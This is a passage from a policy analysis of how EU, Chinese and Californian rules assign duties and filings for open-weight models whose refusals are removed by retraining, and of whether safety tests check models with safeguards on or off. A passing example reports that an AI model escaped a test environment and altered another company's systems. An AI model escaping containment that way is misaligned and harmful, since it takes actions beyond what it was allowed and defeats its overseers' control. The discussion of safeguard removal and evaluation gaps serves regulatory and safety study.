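This argument applies only to the most capable models, because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match those of the most advanced ones. Removing refusals from a small model therefore does not increase systemic risk. The argument also requires that the original model's refusals reduced the risk. GLM-5.2 helped to develop working cyberattack code as released, so removing its safeguards might make little difference to that danger.

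One objection is that the modified model can do nothing that the original could not. The Act describes systemic risk as "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The Commission also refuses to let a provider escape the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, because it reasons that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. On that reasoning, it is hard to see why removing safeguards would add to the risk.

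But that rule determines only whether a model belongs in the category, and a model in the category can pose more or less risk. The Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risk, which implies that the risk can be reduced. The guidelines also list systemic risk separately from capabilities, which implies that one can change without the other. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) likewise note that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same.

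A regulator that accepted this would still need a way to measure the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to score both versions of a model on a few broad abilities and add up the differences:

distance = |original₁ − modified₁| + |original₂ − modified₂| + …

A model that had lost its refusals and kept its abilities would score close to zero, and so would count as the same model. Their other method compares the two versions' answers question by question and corrects for agreement by chance:

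similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example, the original refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests, and the modified copy refuses only 5 of those 95 and answers everything else. They respond alike to 10 requests, with both refusing 5 and both answering 5. Two unrelated models with the same refusal rates would agree on 9.5% by chance, so the similarity is (0.10 − 0.095) ÷ 0.905, or about 0.006 on a scale where 1 means identical. On a general knowledge test, they would probably score close to 1. Whether the copy looks new therefore depends largely on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the cut-off for either method to policymakers.

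Another objection is that the modifier used only 1/167,000 of the compute the test requires. Under the guidelines, the test is only indicative and each case is assessed individually, so falling short cannot be conclusive. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document binds courts, but the FAQ suggests how the Commission's staff expect to apply the rule.

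The most serious objection comes from the Commission's own reason for giving modifiers duties. For systemic-risk models, the Commission justifies shifting duties to the modifier in its guidelines by saying that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the risk. But any developer that publishes weights can foresee that somebody will remove the refusals, and can test the model without them before release. By the Commission's reasoning, then, responsibility for this change should stay with the original developer. Someone could answer that both should have duties, since foreseeing a change is different from controlling it, but the guidelines do not provide for that.

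The wording of the guidelines allows the argument, but the Commission seems unlikely to adopt it soon. A hobbyist could also argue that giving away a modified copy is not a commercial activity.

### Who is responsible for smaller modifications

The law firm Orrick's article *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modified copy if the modifier is not a provider. Orrick interprets this to mean that the original provider remains responsible, even though it did not make the change, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. Orrick also notes that the guidelines do not specify whether one modifier's successive changes add up towards the one-third mark, and advises modifiers to keep a running total.

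Orrick's reading suits a commercial licence better than an open release. The terms Orrick recommends include requirements to report changes, allow audits and pay any resulting fines, which a company can impose on a bank that licenses its model. A developer that posts weights online often does not know who has changed them, and the Act does not require modifiers to tell it. Orrick's terms could also disqualify the developer from the open-source exemption. A ban on removing safeguards might do the same, although the guidelines allow proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses such as cyberattacks.

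The guidelines also give Orrick's reading too little support. They extend a developer's continuing duties to later work that the developer does or commissions, but say that "different considerations apply" when somebody else modifies the model. It would be strange to expect Meta or Alibaba to update its documentation every time a stranger uploads a variant. A narrower reading is more plausible, in which the original developer must account for foreseeable tampering when it assesses its own release, but nobody has a provider's duties for the modified copy as a separate model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) also treats it as unclear whether some modified models are unregulated, and attributes this to the Act's failure to define an AI model.

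A modifier's choice of name might fill part of the gap. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that puts its brand on a general-purpose model should become its provider, by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems. In their example, a firm called Prompt Company becomes a provider if it names the model "PromptCompany-GPT" but not if it names it "UnicornGPT". This makes sense for a business that trades on its reputation, but it works badly for modified copies on Hugging Face, where the uploader's account name appears in front of every model's name. If that counted as branding, someone who had only compressed a file would become a provider, which conflicts with the Commission's position that a modifier becomes one only by making a significant change.

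### China: a new service needs its own provider

China's Interim Measures contain no test of how much a model has changed. Such a test is unnecessary because the duties fall on whoever provides the service. A company that downloads open weights and uses them to run a public chatbot in mainland China is itself a provider, whether or not it has modified them.

The provider's duties explain why the authorities treat such a model as new. Article 9 makes providers responsible for generated content as if they had produced it. Article 14 requires them to stop illegal content and correct its cause, for example by retraining the model. The original developer cannot do this for a copy on another company's servers.

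The procedure therefore depends largely on who runs the model. If a business passes its customers' requests to a model that the developer has already filed with the CAC, it can use a lighter procedure, and the developer's filters can still operate. If the business runs the weights itself, it loses those filters. If it also retrains the model, the tests behind the developer's filing may no longer describe how the model answers. A training run of 10^20 FLOP can have this effect as easily as a much larger one, so the Chinese approach avoids the main weakness of the one-third rule.

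Under China's generative AI rules, a modifier who only uploads the altered weights probably does not provide a service, for the same reasons as an original developer who only uploads a model. The weakness of this approach is that responsibility then begins with the first company to offer the copy to the public, and that company may not know what the modifier changed. Article 7 requires providers to use foundation models from lawful sources, but it does not say whether a copy without safeguards counts as a lawful source.

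### California counts the modifier's own computing power

SB 53 counts a developer's later training, including reinforcement learning (training by reward), towards its frontier model threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. For example, a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, and has therefore trained a frontier model.

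The rule does not make someone a frontier developer for a small modification. Suppose the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and someone else uses another 10^20 to remove its refusals. The copy's total is above the 10^26 threshold, but only the modifier's own training counts. They would have to use more than 10^26 operations themselves, which is over half the original training. The result should be the same under New York's RAISE Act.

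SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The statute does not define the phrase. The requirement clearly covers a developer that weakens its own model's safeguards and releases the result, but it does not require the developer to report on copies that others have modified.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, did assign responsibility for such copies. The legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It used the term "covered model derivative" for unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered without much further training. Someone who modified a covered model became the developer of a new one only if they fine-tuned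 it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent its model and the derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill also required the developer to be able to shut down copies it controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded.

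This would have closed the gap that the Commission's guidelines leave open. It would also have placed the duty on the developer, which could test the model before release. Critics argued that a company could not reasonably answer for whatever strangers did with its weights, and that the bill would discourage open releases. The "reasonable care" standard partly addressed these objections, since it did not make the developer liable for every harmful derivative. But a developer that knew how easily anyone could remove its model's refusals would have found it hard to rely on them as its main precaution, and for some models the only careful course might have been to withhold the weights. The bill also placed no duties on small modifiers, even those who removed safeguards deliberately. Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, objecting that the bill regulated models by their size and cost regardless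 of how risky their uses were.

### Proposals to regulate modifiers directly

Williams and colleagues wrote before the Commission's guidelines appeared, with the EU and the UK in mind. They considered three approaches: regulating modifiers, requiring original developers to guard against modification, and relying on voluntary guidance and existing civil liability. They recommended starting with guidance and duties for original developers, and adding duties for some modifiers if those measures were not enough.

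Williams and colleagues suggest duties for original developers but acknowledge that many of these, such as monitoring fine-tuning and vetting modifiers, would be impractical for open models. The remaining duties apply before release and include testing how dangerous the model becomes after modification, leaving a margin of safety for that, and warning modifiers about risky changes.

Williams and colleagues propose a test for modifiers that starts with whether the law already regulates the original model. If it does, a modifier has duties if they intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way, or if they have some other reason to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning against it from the original developer. The modifier would have to register with an authority and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had added other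 protections. Williams and colleagues suggest a possible exemption where the original developer has shown that the model cannot pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

The table shows who would have duties for a modified copy under three of these tests if the original took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. The EU threshold would then be about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Modification | European Commission's guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Williams and colleagues |
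|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate removal of refusals, 10^20 FLOP | Modifier only if the change in systemic risk counts | Original developer | Modifier |
| Business customisation that weakens refusals unnoticed, 10^21 FLOP | Not the modifier on the compute test | Original developer | Modifier only if there were other signs of danger |
| Further training, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Not the modifier on the compute test | Modifier | Modifier if the risk may be unacceptable |
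| Further training, 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Modifier | Modifier | Modifier if the risk may be unacceptable |
| Compression of someone else's copy without refusals | Not the modifier on the compute test | Original developer | Unclear |

Of the three proposals, the one by Williams and colleagues best fits the removal of safeguards. It covers cheap, deliberate removal and usually spares a firm that accidentally weakened a model's refusals while training it on its own documents. But an accidentally weakened model can be just as dangerous, and a modifier who doesn't test the refusals won't know they have weakened. The proposal is also vague about repackaging. Someone who compresses a copy that has already lost its refusals has not altered any safeguards, yet may do more than the original modifier to get the model onto ordinary computers.

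The proposal would also restrict publication more than it first appears to. A security company could keep a model without refusals on its own machines and meet the requirement by limiting access. Someone who uploads the same model to a public site cannot limit what people do with it, and training in new refusals would defeat the purpose of the upload. If the model was dangerous enough, the proposal would in practice prohibit publishing it. That may be justified for the most capable models, but it is a much stronger measure than registration, and legislators would need evidence for it. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce" in early 2025. They suggest this is partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

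Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification introduces or amplifies risk. They would also keep an unmodified version for comparison. If the original does not produce the harmful output under standard tests, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification. This comparison works well when a firm has trained a model on bad data. When safeguards have been removed, it would nearly always lead to blaming the modifier, because the original refuses and the copy does not. That would be true even if the original developer knew before release that anyone could remove the refusals in an afternoon.

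## What must be filed, and by whom

Anyone who offers a modified model to the public in China must file paperwork for it, however little computing power the modification took. In the EU, most modifiers have nothing to file because few become providers. California's SB 53 rarely applies to modifiers either, although a separate state law on training data can apply to much smaller firms. None of the three regimes requires the original developer to file again just because someone else has changed the model's weights.

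### China's three procedures

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in Bit Wise's translation. The phrase comes from older internet rules. *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, an article by 李 and 徐 from the law firm Guantao, quotes the definition, which covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can mobilise people. In practice, officials apply the phrase to nearly all generative AI products open to the public, although a chatbot that answers one user at a time does not fit the definition neatly.

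Companies deal with three separate procedures.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Service providers, and firms that give technical support for deep synthesis | Whoever runs a model as a public service | Whoever offers an application that directly calls a filed model |
| Office | Central CAC, through a website | Provincial CAC, then central CAC | Local CAC |
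| Main documents | Signed commitment, description of safety management, self-assessment, text for publication | Form, safety assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions, test accounts | Much the same, without the safety assessment report |
| Timing | Due within 10 working days of launch | About two months on average in Beijing | Several weeks to several months |
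| Result | Filing number | Filing number | Launch number |

*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a city government guide from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, lists the documents required for algorithm filing, large-model filing and registration. For the algorithm filing, a company first submits its own details. Only after the authorities approve these can it enter the algorithm. It then publishes a short account of how the algorithm works and what it is for.

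Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a generative model needs an algorithm filing as well as the generative AI filing, so a cautious company will make both. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a product's search and ranking algorithms need an algorithm filing, while its generative part needs only the generative AI filing. But Article 17 expressly requires algorithm filing for generative services, as do the deep synthesis rules. In a note on investment in AI companies, Han Kun Law Offices (2026), a Chinese firm, lists both filings among the core qualifications these companies need, along with the licence or filing required for Chinese internet services.

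The generative AI filing is much more work. According to the Guangzhou guide, it goes as follows:

1. The company reports to the provincial CAC and gets the form.
2. It assesses its own model, writes the documents and sets up test accounts, some with its extra content filter on and some with it off.
3. The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and submits again.
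4. The provincial office passes the application to the central CAC, which does its own review and issues a number if the model passes.

*网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (SAMR, 2025), a national standard from China's market regulator, supports the filing process. It suggests that the attached lists contain at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions, and that companies update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.

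Scholars have disagreed about whether this is a registration or a licence. According to Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. The steps in Guangzhou support Sheehan's account. A company can't formally fail, according to a lawyer cited in Bit Wise, but it can spend a long time repeating the testing and retraining. The algorithm rules that Article 17 refers to allow filing after launch, but officials test a generative model before it goes online, so the practice is stricter than those rules.

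China sets no national deadline for the authorities to process a filing. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported in February that Beijing had cut its average to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance. By then Beijing had filed 216 models, more than anywhere else in China, so offices with less practice may well be slower.

The latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November, lists 1,245 services that had completed the full filing by 31 October and 955 applications or functions that had completed registration. At the end of June the totals were 988 and 598, according to *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), from the filing agent AppInChina. Full filings grew by 26% in those four months and registrations by 60%. More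 and more Chinese companies are building on somebody else's filed model, though the totals do not show how many filed services run on modified open weights.

### Why changing the weights leads to a full filing

The CAC notice allows registration only for applications that directly call the capabilities of an already filed model, through a programming interface or "other means". A company that has retrained a model cannot meet that condition, because nobody has filed the retrained version. Applicants for registration can omit the safety assessment report only because the original developer has already submitted one, and that report does not cover the retrained model.

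Self-hosting an unmodified copy is less clear-cut. The weights are identical to those in the filed service, so a company could argue that running them on its own servers is one of the "other means". The argument is weak because the developer filed a service that includes a user agreement, a keyword list and a content filter, not just the weights.

Sabio, the most explicit source on this point, writes that a company will more likely need the full filing if it independently deploys an open-source model for public use, fine-tunes one, merges or distils models, or uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights. Changing only the interface or the standing instructions does not normally create a new model. Letting an unchanged model look things up in a company's own documents is less clear-cut, and he advises asking the local CAC. As a filing agent,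 Sabio has some commercial interest in concluding that companies need to file, but his reading follows from the CAC's own wording, and his guide mostly promotes the lighter procedure.

A company that wants to remove the refusals therefore cannot use the lighter procedure. It must submit its own safety assessment and let officials test the modified model. These requirements are a real obstacle to selling access to an uncensored model in China, even though they don't mention the removal of safeguards. If a modified model passes, other companies should be able to register applications that call it, as they can with any other filed model.

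Models that run on a user's own device can need filing too. Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October, three run on mobile phones. Under the SAMR standard, providers of such services should activate the model through an official channel, check its output against a keyword list, keep logs and send security updates when the device is online. A company that puts a modified model inside a phone app can do all this, but a developer that only uploads weights can't.

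The original developer has to keep its filing current. Article 17 requires filers to report changes and to cancel a filing when the service ends, and the algorithm rules allow 10 working days for reporting a change. Under the SAMR standard, a provider should also repeat its safety assessment after a major update to its model. Apple, for example, completed a filing in November when it extended Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). All of these duties concern changes to the filer's own service, so Alibaba does not have to report when others retrain its Qwen models.

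Even the duty to report one's own changes seems to result in few filings. The CAC recorded only one changed filing in September and October, when more than 1,100 services were already on its list. Chinese developers update their models far more often than that. The CAC's figures don't show whether most updates leave the filed information unchanged or companies aren't reporting them.

Some modified models also require a safety assessment. Since July 2026, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot for continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual companion, has had to submit one to its provincial CAC at launch. It must do so again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Han Kun Law Offices' newsletter *汉坤专递* (2026).

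### What EU providers send, keep and publish

In China, providers must show a generative AI service to officials before releasing it to the public. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers must prepare documents but submit them only if the AI Office asks. Only providers of models with systemic risk must contact the authorities without being asked.

| Document | Who receives it | When | Does a qualifying open-source release remove it? |
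|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of systemic risk | Commission | Within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that the model will | No |
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Ready at release, then kept current | Yes, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Information for downstream firms | Companies that build on the model | Ready at release, then kept current | Yes, unless the model poses systemic risk |
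| Training-data summary | The public | At release | No |
| Safety framework under the Code | AI Office | Within five business days of the provider confirming it | No |
| Model Report under the Code | AI Office | Normally by release | No |
| Serious-incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days under the Code | No |

The notification can be due long before the model is available to download. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate the total computing power used for training before starting the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period starts then. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, so a company that downloads weights can check whether the original model is on it.

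Technical documentation covers the model's design, size, licence, training process, data, computing power and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, it also covers evaluations, adversarial testing and the work done to align it. Firms that build on the model get a shorter document explaining what the model can and can't do and how to integrate it.

The AI Office provides a template for the training-data summary. The provider lists its large public datasets, describes its other sources and names the web domains that supplied the most text. If it keeps training the model on new data, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner after an important change. A modifier that became a provider through abliteration would have almost nothing to summarise, because it would have added no training data.

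The Code of Practice turns the Act's general safety duties into two reports. A provider that has signed the Code sends the AI Office a framework setting out how it will assess systemic risk and when it will consider a risk acceptable. It then sends a Model Report for each model, explaining why release is justified. A provider that has not signed must still show the AI Office by other means that it meets the Act's duties.

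The Model Report is also the one document here that an original developer might have to update because of someone else's modification of the model. Under the Code, the developer must revise the report when it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. For example, if the report relied on refusals that the developer thought would survive tampering, and somebody then published an easy way to remove them, the developer would have to revise it. A developer whose report had assumed from the start that people would remove the refusals would not need to revise it for that reason.

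The Code sets the deadline for a provider's first incident report by the type of harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. If the model's weights are open, the provider may find this out from the news or may never find out.

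If criminals attack a hospital with a modified copy, it is unclear whether the original developer's model was "involved". A modifier below the one-third mark is usually not a provider, so if the original developer does not report the attack as a model incident, nobody has to. The better reading is that the developer should report what it knows. Reporting takes little effort and is not an admission of fault, and the AI Office would otherwise have no systematic way to learn what people do with modified copies. If the original model is below the systemic-risk level, the Act does not require its provider to report incidents.

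### The voluntary federal review

The nearest federal counterpart to these filings is the voluntary review under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to write a classified test of models' cyber abilities. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. These partners are selected early users, such as operators of critical infrastructure. A draft that Trump had declined to sign less than two weeks earlier allowed 90 days.

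The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, including for publishing or releasing models, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still asks whether officials could use the review to extract concessions from developers, since the classified threshold lets them widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

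On 4 August, officials previewed the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. People familiar with the meeting said that open-weight models were exempt but that the government was considering including them. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, also reported that the government would not publish the framework. This makes the exemption hard to track, because officials could change it without public notice.

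MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption for open-weight models partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, that version would skip the review, even though Meta could not recall the weights after publishing them.

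Reviewing an open model is useful even if someone later removes its safeguards. The order's test measures cyber ability, and most of that ability remains after the refusals are removed, so the government could use the result to assess modified copies as well as the original. This is a stronger reason for review than the one MacCarthy gives in reply to the usual defence of the exemption, which is that review is pointless when anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. This is true but not very persuasive, because a closed developer can watch for both and cut off the customer.

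The Chinese developers that lead in open weights have little reason to give American intelligence agencies early access to their models, so a voluntary review that included open models would mainly delay American ones. CAISI can still test Chinese models once the weights are public, but by then everyone else has them too.

### California's published reports

SB 53 relies mostly on publication. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and limits catastrophic risk, review it every year, and post any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

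Every frontier developer must produce a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, listing its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

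Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours for incident reports when it takes effect in January.

The definition of an incident suits stolen weights better than published ones. It includes unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that results in death or injury. If a developer publishes weights under a licence that allows changes, someone who removes the refusals has permission to do so. If the licence forbids removing safeguards, the same act might count as unauthorised, so a restrictive licence could leave a developer with more incidents to report. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised is a separate category that doesn't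 depend on permission. A mass-casualty attack with a modified copy could fall under it, although the statute does not settle whether the copy is still the original developer's model.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If the developer of an open-weight model claimed in a published report that its trained refusals protect against misuse, while knowing that anyone could remove them in an afternoon, it would have trouble defending the claim as reasonable.

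Few modifiers will have to file these reports, but another California law, AB 2013, has no compute threshold. It took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of their training data. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, with fine-tuning listed as an example. The law does not regulate refusals, but a firm that trained a model on thousands of dangerous questions with helpful answers would have to describe that dataset, and readers could infer its purpose.

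### One retrained model in three cities

Suppose a small firm with a Chinese subsidiary downloads an open-weight model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The firm retrains the model with 10^21 FLOP so that it no longer refuses requests. The firm then runs the model on its own servers as a general chatbot for the public in Shanghai, Paris and Los Angeles, and does not share the new weights.

| | Shanghai | Paris | Los Angeles |
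|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to an authority | Algorithm filing, and generative AI service filing with safety assessment, attachments and test accounts | Nothing, in the usual case | Nothing |
| Shown to the public | Model name, filing number and a short account of the algorithm | A notice that users are talking to a machine | Training-data summary under AB 2013 |
| New paperwork for the original developer | None | None, unless its Model Report no longer holds | None |

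In Shanghai the firm can't use registration, because it has changed the weights and hosts the model itself. It has to apply to the Shanghai office of the CAC and wait for the central CAC's number before launch. It probably won't get one for the current model, because the SAMR standard sets a refusal rate of at least 95% for questions a model ought to refuse. The firm would have to restore many of the refusals it removed. It also needs the ordinary licence or filing for a Chinese website.

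In Paris the firm's 10^21 FLOP is about 1/17,000 of the one-third mark, so on the compute test it is not the provider of a new model. Two things could change that. The Commission might decide that removing the refusals significantly increased systemic risk, in which case the firm would have to:

- notify the Commission
- document the modification for the authorities and for firms that build on the model
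- publish a copyright policy and a summary of its retraining data
- assess and reduce the systemic risks, and give the AI Office the Code's framework and Model Report or equivalent evidence
- report serious incidents
- appoint a representative if it is based outside the EU.

If the original developer had clearly excluded the EU from its release, the firm would become the provider of the whole model and would have to describe training data it had never seen.

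In Los Angeles, the firm falls far below SB 53's threshold. The June order also imposes no requirements on the firm, although the exemption for open-weight models may not cover a modified copy kept on the firm's own servers. If that copy scored above the classified cyber threshold, the government could invite the firm to take part, but the firm could decline.

If the firm gave up the chatbot and instead uploaded the retrained weights for anyone to download, it would probably no longer have to make its two Shanghai filings, because it would not be running a service. Nothing would change in Paris. In Los Angeles it would probably still have to produce the training-data summary, which would then be the only document required in any of the three cities.

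## Whether security assessments test models with safeguards on or off

An assessment shows how a modified copy will behave only if the testers examined the weights as a modifier could change them. Testers can examine a model in three conditions:

- A service test covers the product as users meet it, with the trained refusals and the host's filters both working.
- A raw-weights test covers the unmodified weights without the host's filters, which leaves only the built-in safeguards.
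- A tampering test covers weights that the testers have first changed, for example by training out the refusals.

Test results can differ greatly depending on which safeguards are on. Suppose testers send a model 100 dangerous requests. The model refuses 90, and the host's filter blocks eight of the ten answers it does give. The testers would find two harmful answers if they tested the hosted service and ten if they tested the raw weights. If they then removed the refusals, they might find 97.

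Assessments also differ in whether they measure safeguards or ability. A safeguard test counts how often the model refuses, so its result no longer holds once somebody removes the refusals. An ability test measures how well the model performs a dangerous task, such as breaking into a network. Its result still applies to a modified copy, which keeps most of that ability. But an ability test counts a refusal as a failure, so testers who leave the refusals in place may underestimate what a modified copy can do.

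None of the three regimes plainly requires a tampering test. China's filing process includes something close to a raw-weights test. The EU's Code of Practice points towards tampering tests for the most capable models, and US law prescribes no particular test.

### What the Chinese standard measures

China's generative AI filing is based on *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it. It builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards.

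Neither text is a law. The 2024 Geopolitechs newsletter article *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* described TC260-003 as legally unenforceable but important in practice, because regulators had no other detailed criteria for the assessments that the Interim Measures require. The "T" in the 2025 standard's number marks it as recommended. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, doubts how far anyone can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

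The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. It sets a minimum number of test questions for every risk and a minimum number of blocked keywords for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 100 | 50 |
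| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, reputation, privacy | No minimum | 20 |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless medical answers | No minimum | 20 |

These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions. The overall minimums are 10,000 keywords and 2,000 questions, so companies choose how to distribute the rest.

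A company also needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. It stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

The company then draws samples from its training data and question banks.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
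|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

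A model can therefore pass with 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, or after answering 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused. TC260-003 set almost the same figures, but it required separate samples of 1,000 for keyword checks and for checks by a classification model (software that sorts text into categories). The 2025 standard combines the two.

The test of answers is unusually strict for a rule about services, because both texts define the content under test as "original content that is directly output by the model", before any further processing. A company therefore can't reach 90% by filtering out a model's bad answers. This makes the test close to a test of the raw weights. Officials can check the result through test accounts that companies set up with the extra filter off.

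### Why a pass says little about a modified copy

The Chinese test counts a refusal as a good answer. A model that knows nothing about making nerve agents would pass, and so would one that knows a great deal but refuses to discuss it. The test results would not distinguish the two, even though only the second would become dangerous if someone removed the refusals from both.

The standard's list of risks also has no entry for help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. A tester could put such questions under national security or terrorism, but the standard doesn't require any, so a company could pass without anyone asking its model about pathogens. TC260-003 told providers to watch for models that could write malware, help to create biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or copy themselves. But it set no test or pass mark for these, and the requirements of the 2025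 standard leave the instruction out.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never acquired, so rules on training data could limit what a modified model can do. The rules require companies to filter their data and avoid any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". That phrase refers mainly to the risks in the first four groups. An ordinary virology paper falls under none of them, so the filter would leave it in.

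The 2025 standard also requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and to audit open-source components for vulnerabilities. These checks help a company that builds on another developer's weights find what an earlier modifier added, but they don't help the original developer find out which safeguards someone could later remove.

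The standard works better against a company that offers a modified copy to the public, since a model without refusals will fail the 95% test. TC260-003 also required providers building on a third party's foundation model to use one filed with the authorities. Geopolitechs wrote that enforcing this rule would hurt the many Chinese start-ups then using Meta's Llama 2. The 2025 standard's requirements do not include the rule, so the main check is now the assessment of the company's own service.

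### China's frameworks on open models

Chinese authorities have used non-binding documents to recognise the risks of open weights. TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework series as a governance "toolbox" and a technical document rather than binding law. China Daily (2025) reports that, according to the preface, TC260 updated the framework partly because the release of efficient, lightweight open models had made AI systems much easier to deploy.

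According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. It covers two risks: that defects in a base model can spread and grow as others fine-tune and deploy it, and that open foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The second comes close to describing the deliberate removal of safeguards.

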